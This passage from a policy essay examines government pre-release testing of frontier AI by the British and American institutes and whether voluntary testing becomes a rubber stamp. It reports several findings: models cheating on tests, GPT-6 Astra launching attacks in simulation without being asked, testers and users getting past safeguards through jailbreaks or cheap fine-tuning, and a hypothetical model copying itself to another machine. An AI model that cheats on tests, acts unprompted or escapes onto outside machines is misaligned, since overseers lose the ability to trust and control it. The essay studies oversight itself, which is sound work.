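Single companies can halt work temporarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with some of their work after their incidents. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general and lasting halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that careful companies can make it safe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts the last point without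 arguing for it, and that he has to assert it because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise.

Pause advocates and lab-engaged researchers disagree mainly about whether better controls can keep pace with more capable models. If controls can keep up, METR's remedies are enough and a halt would give up a lot for little benefit. If they can't, an embedded evaluator will mostly be well placed to explain what went wrong afterwards. The incidents of 2026 fit either view. The failures were ordinary and fixable, such as an open connection and an alert that staff misjudged, but they occurred at three organisations that specialise in this work.

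### What a test at release can still prevent

Testing before release can still help prevent harm by customers. METR's own examples of such harm are cyberattacks by criminals using a company's service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. People who would misuse a model in these ways can't use it before release unless they steal it, so a test before release comes in time. Testing can also find flaws that would endanger honest customers. CAISI found such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, though they were fixed after launch.

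Testing before release can partly address the risk from agents that act without instruction. It can't protect the developer from its own agents, but it can give warning of what they might do on thousands of customers' computers, as AISI's test of Astra did.

Whether a test comes too late depends largely on which release it precedes. A test timed for a general launch would have come after the Glasswing partners began using Mythos 5. The voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409 at least allows for a test before partners get access.

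Some harms appear only after launch, so a test at release comes too early to catch them. CFG notes that people found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch, despite thorough testing beforehand. It also cites research in which people removed a model's safeguards with a little further training, for as little as $200. The developer of a closed model can respond by changing its filters or withdrawing access.

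It can do neither with an open-weight model. A test before release is then the last chance to keep a dangerous model from spreading, and would be even if every company had solved the problems of internal use.

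## The objection that voluntary testing becomes a rubber stamp

Testing before release can protect the public only if testers are free to look for problems and report them. In Britain and the United States, the company that made the model decides whether testers see it. Critics fear that such testing will become a rubber stamp, with testers approving whatever a company submits and adding legitimacy but no safety.

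### Who makes the charge

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) makes this objection most fully, under the heading "Testing without teeth". The institute, a British research organisation, had interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. It compared AISI's position to testing new drugs against standards chosen only by the manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval. It argued that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

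In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) similarly argues, about the American plans, that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, accepts that CAISI's evaluations may be rigorous but thinks they are not independent of industry, partly because the centre describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that independent checks weaken when laboratories police their own models and the government's role is unclear.

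All of these critics are outsiders. Among people who have tested models with a developer's consent, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, comes closest to making this objection. Because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side", he says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He blames this dependence for short testing periods and limited access. But he was talking about outside testers in general and did not claim that they approve whatever they receive. Neither he nor the other critics quoted here used the words "rubber stamp". We therefore have good evidence that testers find their dependence awkward, but much less evidence that researchers who work with the laboratories expect government tests to become worthless.

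### How dependence could weaken a test

Even honest testers could produce results that reassure people too much if their access to a model is limited. Axios reports that outside testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they reach before they can finish a large test. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that testers could usually only send prompts and could not see the training data. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version of a model and the public gets another. A small late change can undo a safety feature, so this can happen even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

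Money is less of a problem for government testers than for private ones. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, while AISI and CAISI are publicly funded. But good tests are becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer wanted to test whether models could exploit serious unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost between a tenth and a fifth of CAISI's annual budget.

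Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. A hurried test is more likely to miss a danger, and outsiders can't tell a model with a missed danger from a safe one.

Secrecy can also make the published results look better than the full results. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* explains that the institute can't release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason, but readers can't tell whether the institute withheld a particular result to protect the public or to spare a company. Suppose that testers find a serious problem in 40 of 100 models, and publish every favourable result but only half of the unfavourable ones. Even if every report were accurate, the public would see 60 favourable reports out of 80, or 75%, although only 60% of the models had done well.

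Staff also move from AI companies to the government institutes that test their models. CEPA, a policy research organisation, credits AISI's hiring from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories with helping to build the companies' trust. A former colleague recalled on Lawfare that the American institute's early staff included Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Governments have little choice, since most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. A tester who hopes to return to such a company might hesitate to embarrass it. No public case shows that this has happened at either institute.

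Finally, companies and politicians can cite a test as reassurance, even if the testers refuse to certify any model as safe. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale, it cited CAISI's praise for the safeguards. The White House had by then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so readers could not check Anthropic's account against a published report.

### The companies that withheld models in 2024

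Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without giving AISI access to them, and that Anthropic had not yet allowed any testing before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, citing recent reporting, said that three of the four major developers had failed to provide access before release. The companies had agreed at Bletchley to government testing only about six months earlier.

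The companies gave practical reasons. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained about having to jump through hoops in every country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Clark's explanation is fairly credible, because by the end of the year AISI had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Meta reportedly still had no agreement with the American institute two years later, which makes Clegg's explanation less convincing.

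These refusals don't fit the simplest version of the rubber-stamp objection, because a company that expected automatic approval would have gained a useful endorsement by taking part. But the refusals support the claim about dependence, since AISI could do nothing when a company refused.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the American request

The next time AISI lost access, it was harder to blame a company. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without AISI having tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* presents this as Anthropic's refusal, and as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. It was not quite the first, given what had happened in early 2024.

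Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. A senior official's reason, as repeated by Mint, was that "they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with its partners. According to Business Standard, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

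It isn't clear whether the government's request is the reason AISI didn't test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only American organisations had the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, repeated this to a parliamentary committee and added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. So OpenAI gave AISI a new model within days of Anthropic withholding one. Either the policy was less consistent than the official claimed, or American testers had finished with Astra in time for AISI to test it. Anthropic may also have limited the model for its own reasons. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

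Pressure from a government is a different problem from pressure from a company. The White House wanted an American test first, which could mean more scrutiny at home, and was not trying to spare OpenAI or Anthropic an awkward result. But this would have delayed or prevented a second opinion from the larger British institute, which can't appeal against a decision made in Washington.

The British government announced on 12 October that it had kept its access. NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg story, called this a reversal of the American policy and reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. The 17 days run from the first newspaper report of the restriction to the first report of its end, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter.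 Ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access.

Narayan named one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This was weak evidence of a full recovery, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI provided better evidence on 1 December, when it published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The position for Anthropic's latest models is still uncertain. Narayan wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

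### Money and leadership

AISI is much larger than CAISI, though estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, so these ratios imply roughly $60 million to $80 million for AISI. By Transformer's figures, AISI also has nearly twice as much money per employee, which can pay for computing time and custom tests.

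The difference seems to show in the results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, or it may have reported them privately or in classified form. Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff, with Christiano as head of AI safety, as among the strongest in Washington.

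CAISI's leadership has been far less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the removal came from the administration's feud with Anthropic. Christiano did not lose his job over his past at OpenAI, which makes it less likely that Burns was removed to guard against industry influence. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official with no such ties, left after three months.

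The White House has since become more involved in the centre's daily work. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. An official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. It could give the testers a hearing they previously lacked, but it could also politicise their findings. Transformer writes that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline in June, and that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

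The main risk for CAISI is therefore that its findings won't matter, rather than that they will become a rubber stamp. In June, the centre's findings made little difference while business leaders and senior officials argued over what to do.

AI companies have defended CAISI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI was among those that discussed with officials the importance of preserving the centre's power. OpenAI has also asked for more money for it. A critic could reply that a company would naturally prefer a small civilian office that can't delay a launch over security agencies that might delay one. That motive and sincere support for testing are both plausible, and OpenAI's own plan for CAISI is consistent with either.

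### What the institutes publish

CAISI used to publish critical reports, at least about foreign models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates".

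These were useful warnings, and the comparison may well have been fair, but a testing body proves its independence from American companies by criticising American models. CAISI's best-known finding of that kind, about ChatGPT Agent, became public through OpenAI's account of it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing, and the assessments known to have followed were of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

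American officials also held back findings before this administration. In October 2024, about 40 researchers tested several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, for NIST and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that NIST never released the report. People familiar with the matter said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had already been very difficult under President Biden. Nobody blamed the companies, which had sent representatives to the exercise, for the decision to withhold the report.

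AISI publishes more, though still on only a small share of the models it tests. What it chooses to publish matters more than the number of reports, because an institute that feared losing access would presumably start by withholding embarrassing results.

### Unfavourable findings

AISI has publicly reported problems with the models it tests: its testers beat GPT-5.5's safeguards, every model it checked had cheated, and GPT-6 Astra launched attacks in simulation without being asked to. The Astra report came out on 28 September, days after news of the American request, when AISI had the most reason to avoid annoying OpenAI.

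AISI's latest report, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, is the most alarming so far about what models can do. AISI hardened the network and didn't build in any deliberate route for an attacker. It gave the models a connection but no passwords, and told them to take control of the company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

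AISI published the test's weaknesses along with the result. The network had no human defenders, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI still described the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

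A report like this is less awkward for OpenAI than it sounds, because although it warns the public, it also shows potential customers that OpenAI's models can do original security research that no model had done before in AISI's tests. The findings about Astra's unrequested attacks and GPT-5.5's safeguards are better evidence of AISI's independence, because no company would choose to advertise them.

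OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished AISI for the critical report on Astra. Two months later, AISI published results for that model's successor, tested with its safeguards off, which would normally require the developer's help. This is one company's behaviour over a short period, but it is the most direct evidence available on whether AISI must flatter a developer to keep its access.

### What consent can buy

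Supporters of the voluntary system argue that a willing developer will show testers more than a reluctant one would under a legal order. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported voluntary work with the two institutes in October 2025, and that AISI had recently highlighted the "deep system access" that developers provided. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that testers could only send prompts. AISI has since obtained models without safeguards and Astra's raw chain of thought, though no British law required developers to provide any of this access.

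Private evaluators have even broader access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes terms that let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire see OpenAI's model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each study requires. They can also talk to the engineers responsible. A law could require a company to hand over the documents, but it would be hard to legally compel an engineer to mention a worry that nobody had written down.

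OpenAI agreed partly under pressure, however. It signed these agreements after the Hugging Face breach and after promising independent assessments in the White House accord, around the time California sued over what the state called a loss of control. It also chose the evaluators. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish what it finds. The agreements show that companies accept outside scrutiny under pressure, including the pressure of a credible threat of legislation.

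Governments can have both legal powers and voluntary cooperation. A regulator with the power to demand a model can still ask for more than the law requires, and a company that expects to deal with it for years has reason to cooperate. The voluntary system does offer speed, since AISI began testing within months of its creation and didn't have to wait for Parliament. AISI also has little reason to ask for powers that might damage its relationships with companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", though ministers and Parliament would make that decision in any case.

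### Regulators that depend on companies

Every regulator of a complicated product depends to some extent on the companies that make it. Drug companies run the clinical trials that regulators judge, and the Ada Lovelace Institute points out that they may also help regulators decide what a trial should measure. Company fees often help fund the regulator. The regulator can still protect the public because it makes the final decision on whether a drug goes on sale. On this view, AISI could safely work closely with OpenAI if it could also refuse OpenAI permission to release a model.

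Aviation shows why that power may not be enough. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei took as his model for AI, can refuse to certify an aircraft, but it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After an investigation, the House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest, that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency, and that agency managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

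AISI lacks the FAA's legal power, but it writes its own tests, runs them with its own staff and keeps the details from developers. A law that let it block a model would stop companies from refusing tests, but it wouldn't help much if the institute were underfunded and had to rely on a company's engineers to tell it what the model could do.

### Signs of a working test

When a model passes, a working test can look the same as a rubber stamp. To tell them apart, one has to look at what happens when a model does badly, and there is already some evidence of that.

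| Sign of a working test | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| It publishes findings that embarrass the developer | Yes, including Astra's unrequested attacks | Assessments known since June 2026 concern Chinese models |
| It keeps its access after criticising a developer | Yes, so far, with OpenAI | Not observable while it publishes no criticism of American models |
| Developers fix what it finds | Partly observable, through system cards | Yes, in the case of ChatGPT Agent |
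| A bad result delays or changes a launch | No public case | No public case |
| The public can see which models it asked for and did not get | Only through leaks, letters and ministers' statements | No |
| Others can compare its findings with how the model later behaved | Only for the few models it names | No |

The evidence counts against calling AISI a rubber stamp, but we don't yet know whether a developer would delay a release if AISI found a problem that took months to fix. There is too little evidence to judge CAISI, though the administration could change that by letting it publish again.

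Both institutes could also let the public check for the last two signs without revealing a dangerous method or a company's secrets. For each model, they could publish whether the developer gave access, how many days the testers had, which safeguards the testers could remove, and whether the developer had fixed the reported problems by launch.

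## What broad support does and does not show

PauseAI, OpenAI and the Trump administration all favour government testing of AI models. People could draw at least four conclusions from this agreement: that testing reduces risk, that its supporters see the danger in the same way, that testing will outlast changes of government, or that its supporters would accept a stricter version. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

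### Whether agreement shows that testing works

An endorsement is evidence that a measure works only if people are more likely to endorse it when it works than when it doesn't. Statisticians divide the first probability by the second to get a likelihood ratio. Suppose a group would endorse testing 80% of the time if testing reduced risk, and 40% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is 2, so the group's endorsement doubles the odds that testing reduces risk.

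The figures in this paragraph are invented for illustration. Suppose each of three camps is twice as likely to endorse testing if it works as if it doesn't. If the camps decide independently, their endorsements multiply the odds that testing works by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If all three rely on the same source, the second and third endorsements add nothing, and the odds only double. A camp may also have so little to lose by endorsing testing that it does so almost regardless of the facts. If a camp would endorse testing 99% of the time if it worked and 90% of the time if it didn't, its endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and three such independent endorsements multiply them by about 1.33.

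| Illustration | Odds multiplied by | Someone who began at 50% moves to | Someone who began at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent endorsements, ratio 2 each | 8 | 89% | 67% |
| Three endorsements that rely on one source, ratio 2 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| Three independent but nearly free endorsements, ratio 1.1 each | 1.33 | 57% | 25% |

Camps with opposed aims are not necessarily independent in this sense. They read the same AISI reports and system cards and reacted to the same events, such as the breach of Hugging Face. If the testers have overestimated what their tests can detect, the camps may all have made the same mistake. They also have some separate evidence, since officials can see classified results and Barnett and Thiergart analyzed for themselves what tests can show. Together, the endorsements are therefore probably stronger evidence than a single one but weaker than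 three independent ones.

A bigger problem is that a campaign group loses nothing by supporting voluntary tests, and a politician loses very little. A refusal is therefore more informative than an endorsement. In the 99% and 90% example, a camp would refuse 1% of the time if testing worked and 10% of the time if it didn't, so one refusal would cut the odds that testing works to a tenth of what they were. But the reasons for a refusal matter. David Sacks objected to the 2026 executive order because of how officials might use the tests, and he could have believed that the tests were very good at finding dangerous models.

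The camps also disagree about what successful testing would do. PauseAI hopes a test will trigger a halt, while the administration hopes tests will help get secure products to market quickly, so PauseAI might call testing a failure even if it did exactly what the administration wants. We can combine their endorsements only as evidence for something they all believe, which is probably that government testers can find dangers that developers miss. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and AISI's on Astra are more direct and better evidence for this than the endorsements.

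### Whether the camps share a diagnosis

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Sunstein (1994) called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they think an obscure species might provide a medicine.

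One of Sunstein's examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences of the past. This let the members finish their work, but Sunstein writes that agreement is "no guarantee of a good outcome" and that they may have preserved old judgments based on ignorance or prejudice.

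The supporters of government testing have settled less than the commissioners, who produced guidelines that a judge could use. The supporters have agreed on a procedure but left open what should follow from a bad result. Their agreement is closer to another kind that Sunstein describes, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about cases. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators have created large agencies through this kind of agreement, telling them to make "feasible" or "reasonable" rules and leaving others to work out what those words mean.

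The philosopher John Rawls argued in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) that an agreement on principles of justice is "worthless" unless people also agree on how to assess evidence, because otherwise they can't settle whether an institution satisfies the principles. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, but supporters of testing have a similar problem. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to another machine during a test and fails. An official might count this as a pass, while Barnett and Thiergart would ask whether the model could have succeeded with better tools.

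Political scientists have a stricter standard for when experts share a diagnosis. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, defined an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised experts who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes a problem and how a policy would affect it;
- standards for judging evidence;
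- a common policy project.

The three camps share part of a policy project and perhaps a general wish to avoid catastrophe, but they don't share causal beliefs. MIRI thinks the main danger comes from building much more capable models at all, while national-lead advocates think much of it comes from a rival building them first. Haas uses shared causal beliefs to distinguish epistemic communities from interest groups. In the international management of whaling, for example, he classes the scientists who studied whales as an epistemic community, the industry's managers as an interest group, and the environmental campaigners as a lobbying coalition, although all three tried to influence policy.

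The staff of AISI, CAISI and METR come closer to his definition than the camps do, because they use similar methods and have similar ideas about what counts as evidence. If they agreed that a particular model was dangerous, that would be stronger evidence of danger than the camps' agreement that someone should test it.

### Whether support would survive a change of power

Rawls distinguished two kinds of agreement that can look the same while they last. One is a *modus vivendi*, such as a treaty between hostile states, which each side keeps only as long as doing so serves its interests. The other is an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same principles, each for their own moral reasons. To tell them apart, he asks whether a group would still support the agreement if it became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century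 would have failed this test. Both thought a ruler should suppress heresy, so any toleration would have ended once one side was strong enough.

Conditional-scaling advocates would probably keep testing if they gained power, because their programme depends on it. Pause advocates would still want some tests, but testing before release would matter much less if a treaty prevented companies from training new frontier models. When national-lead advocates gained power in the Trump administration, they let the American institute continue testing, but with new aims and much less openness.

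The broad support for testing is closer to a *modus vivendi*, which lasts only while it suits each side, than to an overlapping consensus, which each side upholds on principle. Each camp values testing for what it hopes the tests will lead to, so its support could weaken if the results began to favour another camp's policy.

The change from Biden to Trump also suggests that voluntary testing was easier to keep than compulsory reporting, though one change of president isn't much evidence. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make developers share their safety results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Republicans and the industry saw this as overreach, and Trump scrapped the requirement. The institute's testing, which developers could refuse, continued.

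#### Bootleggers and Baptists

A rule can also last because someone makes money from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by the economist Yandle, gives the example of American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day. Neither group had to accept the other's reasons, and regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

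Yandle argued that such rules are hard to reform because they come out of an expensive political struggle, and those who gained from it will defend them. Support can still weaken when technology changes, when costs shift or when voters learn that a rule harms them more than it helps them.

Yandle later applied the theory to AI in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license AI systems. Yandle accepted that Altman's motives might be altruistic, but thought a licence could also give OpenAI an advantage over later competitors, particularly if the company helped set the standards. He called regulation with both kinds of supporters "especially durable".

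The theory fits licensing much better than voluntary testing. A bootlegger gained because the law closed other people's bars, but a voluntary test doesn't stop competitors from selling their models. A developer may gain some public trust by taking part, or hope to avoid stricter rules, but these are weaker reasons to defend the practice. CAISI's agreements also didn't require a long fight in Congress, so a future administration could probably abandon them without one. Compulsory tests might last longer, partly because a large developer might want to keep them as protection from competition if it could afford them more easily than a small one.

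Commercial support doesn't show that a safety measure is bad. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, notes that alliances of this kind "need not be cynical". Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the term "regulatory capture" for cases in which industry bends regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. A company's support for testing is a good reason to check whether this has happened, which would mean looking at what the tests require and whom they exclude.

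A measure can also survive while its purpose changes. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which reviews Yandle's theory and draws on its author's experience in several administrations, found that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly with who is in power. This fits the American institute, whose original justification was safety and whose current one is cyberattacks and competition with China. The next president may find a third reason to keep it. But the reason affects what the institute tests, because an institute meant to protect American networks has an obvious reason to measure hacking ability and less reason to examine whether a model would sabotage its developer's safety research.

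### Whether supporters would accept a stricter version

Many supporters approve of testing without making it a priority. Most polls measure only approval, because respondents don't have to give anything up. Budgets are better evidence of priority. In July 2026 Axios reported that CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, and the Associated Press later put it at $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. The reported budgets are about 12% to 18% of that amount. The estimate comes from a single organisation, but it would have to be several times too high for CAISI to be fully funded.

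Supporters also differ over whether testing is useful, necessary or sufficient, though all of them can truthfully tell a pollster that they support it. If a developer refuses to submit a model, someone who thinks testing is necessary would block the release, while someone who thinks it is merely useful would regret the refusal but allow the release. If the developer submits the model and it passes, someone who thinks testing is sufficient would approve the release. METR, which calls testing before release likely necessary but insufficient, would still want to know whether a thief could steal the model, and PauseAI would ask whether anyone should be allowed to build the next one.

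#### Words and costly acts

What supporters have already given up helps show what they would accept. Suppose that companies willing to accept binding tests would sign a voluntary statement 99% of the time, and unwilling companies 90% of the time. Willing companies are then only 1.1 times as likely to sign as unwilling ones. Suppose also that a willing company would delay a launch at an institute's request half the time, and an unwilling one only 5% of the time. Willing companies are then 10 times as likely to delay. About 24 independent signatures would provide as much evidence of willingness as one delay. These numbers are invented too, but signing a statement is probably also much weaker evidence in reality than losing weeks of sales.

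Meta's long delay in acting on its Bletchley promise shows that signing a pledge can be weak evidence of support. Giving testers a model without its safeguards is a greater commitment, because the company has to trust outsiders with a valuable and dangerous product. OpenAI's apparent willingness to do this even after AISI's critical report on Astra is therefore better evidence. No company is publicly known to have delayed a launch because of an institute's finding.

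Even when a company accepts legal requirements, the size of its commitment depends on when it does so and on the details of the proposal. Endorsing a bill that may never pass carries little risk, and a law that applies to every developer doesn't put any one of them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's October draft, for example, was much narrower than its public calls for a power to block releases.

Companies may also accept a burden because they fear a worse one. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely only after negotiations with the government, weeks after officials had used export controls against Anthropic. Altman called the process "very productive". The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. OpenAI's cooperation shows that it will make concessions when the government might otherwise restrict its products. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would choose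 such a process without that threat.

#### Where the agreement could break

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They wanted researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with researchers who worry about much more capable future systems. They thought the two groups could support the same policies in areas such as disinformation or military AI without first agreeing on which danger was more serious.

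They also warned that such agreements can break down suddenly, because people who avoid discussing their reasons may not know which future questions will divide them. Support for testing seems likely to break down when a test produces a clearly alarming result, since the camps want responses ranging from a private warning to a worldwide halt. Support has not yet faced such a result. Even AISI's findings about Astra didn't force anyone to choose between the model and the principle, because the behaviour seemed fixable.

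An agreement may also be too vague to require anything. Stix and Maas count a certification scheme with named safety tests as a policy, but not the statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. "Governments should test frontier models before release" is somewhere in between. It specifies who should act and when, but not which tests governments should run, how long they should have or what should happen to a model that fails.

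### The case for shallow agreement

Shallow agreement can still be valuable. Stix and Maas recommend it when people are unlikely to settle a disagreement soon but need to act before they do. Both conditions seem to hold here. The camps have argued for years about whether to halt AI development, and models are improving faster than the camps are moving toward agreement. If governments had waited for agreement about the danger, they would probably have no testing institutes.

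Any future policy will need people who know how to examine a frontier model. AISI spent five months building its hardened simulated network, so a government starting from nothing could not set up such tests quickly in an emergency. It would also have to hire experts, arrange secure facilities and persuade developers to share models. An existing institute can do its work under a voluntary scheme, a licensing law or a treaty.

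Support for testing is compatible with support for a halt, since PauseAI and MIRI would both make some use of test results. A pause advocate can therefore reasonably support a voluntary testing institute while thinking its present powers are far too weak. Advocates of a national lead can use the same institute to assess Chinese models, and advocates of conditional scaling can use it to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

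Test results can also change people's minds, which endorsements rarely do. Sunstein thinks incompletely theorized agreements are useful partly because they leave room for new facts. Someone who wants the United States to keep its lead in AI may read that Astra attacked targets without being asked and start to worry about losing control of American models as well as Chinese ones. Someone who wants a pause in AI development may see safeguards improve over several years and become less sure that one is necessary.

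One of the historical examples Stix and Maas offer supports a different point from theirs. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet scientists and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. But they had also developed a common understanding of nuclear deterrence. Their success is evidence for the value of a shared diagnosis, which the AI camps lack. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas also mention, better illustrates agreement among people with different basic beliefs.

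#### What shallow agreement can cost

Some of the benefits Sunstein describes depend on the losing side having another chance. He argues that when judges avoid grand theories, the losing side in a case loses "a decision, but not the world", and may win on another occasion. That is reassuring about most legal disputes, but much less so to someone who thinks a single model could cause a catastrophe, because there might not be another occasion.

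Shallow agreement can also make it easier to put off a harder decision. Haas notes that politicians sometimes use expert information to justify waiting and watching. A government could answer every call for a halt or for binding safeguards by saying that its institute is studying the matter. Stix and Maas acknowledge that if two groups settle too early on one policy, they may stop the discussion that would have led both to prefer another.

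Evidence can help every camp only if they can all see it. AISI publishes enough for pause campaigners, companies and foreign officials to argue about the same results. CAISI's unpublished assessments may help the administration, but nobody else can use them to test their views or argue for stronger rules. The argument for shallow agreement is therefore currently much stronger in Britain than in the United States.

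Stix and Maas want these agreements to stay tied to concrete policies. For testing, the camps could try to agree in advance on what would count as a failure, such as a model copying itself to an outside machine and continuing to run there. They would still disagree about the right response, but they could no longer postpone that argument by disputing whether the model had failed.
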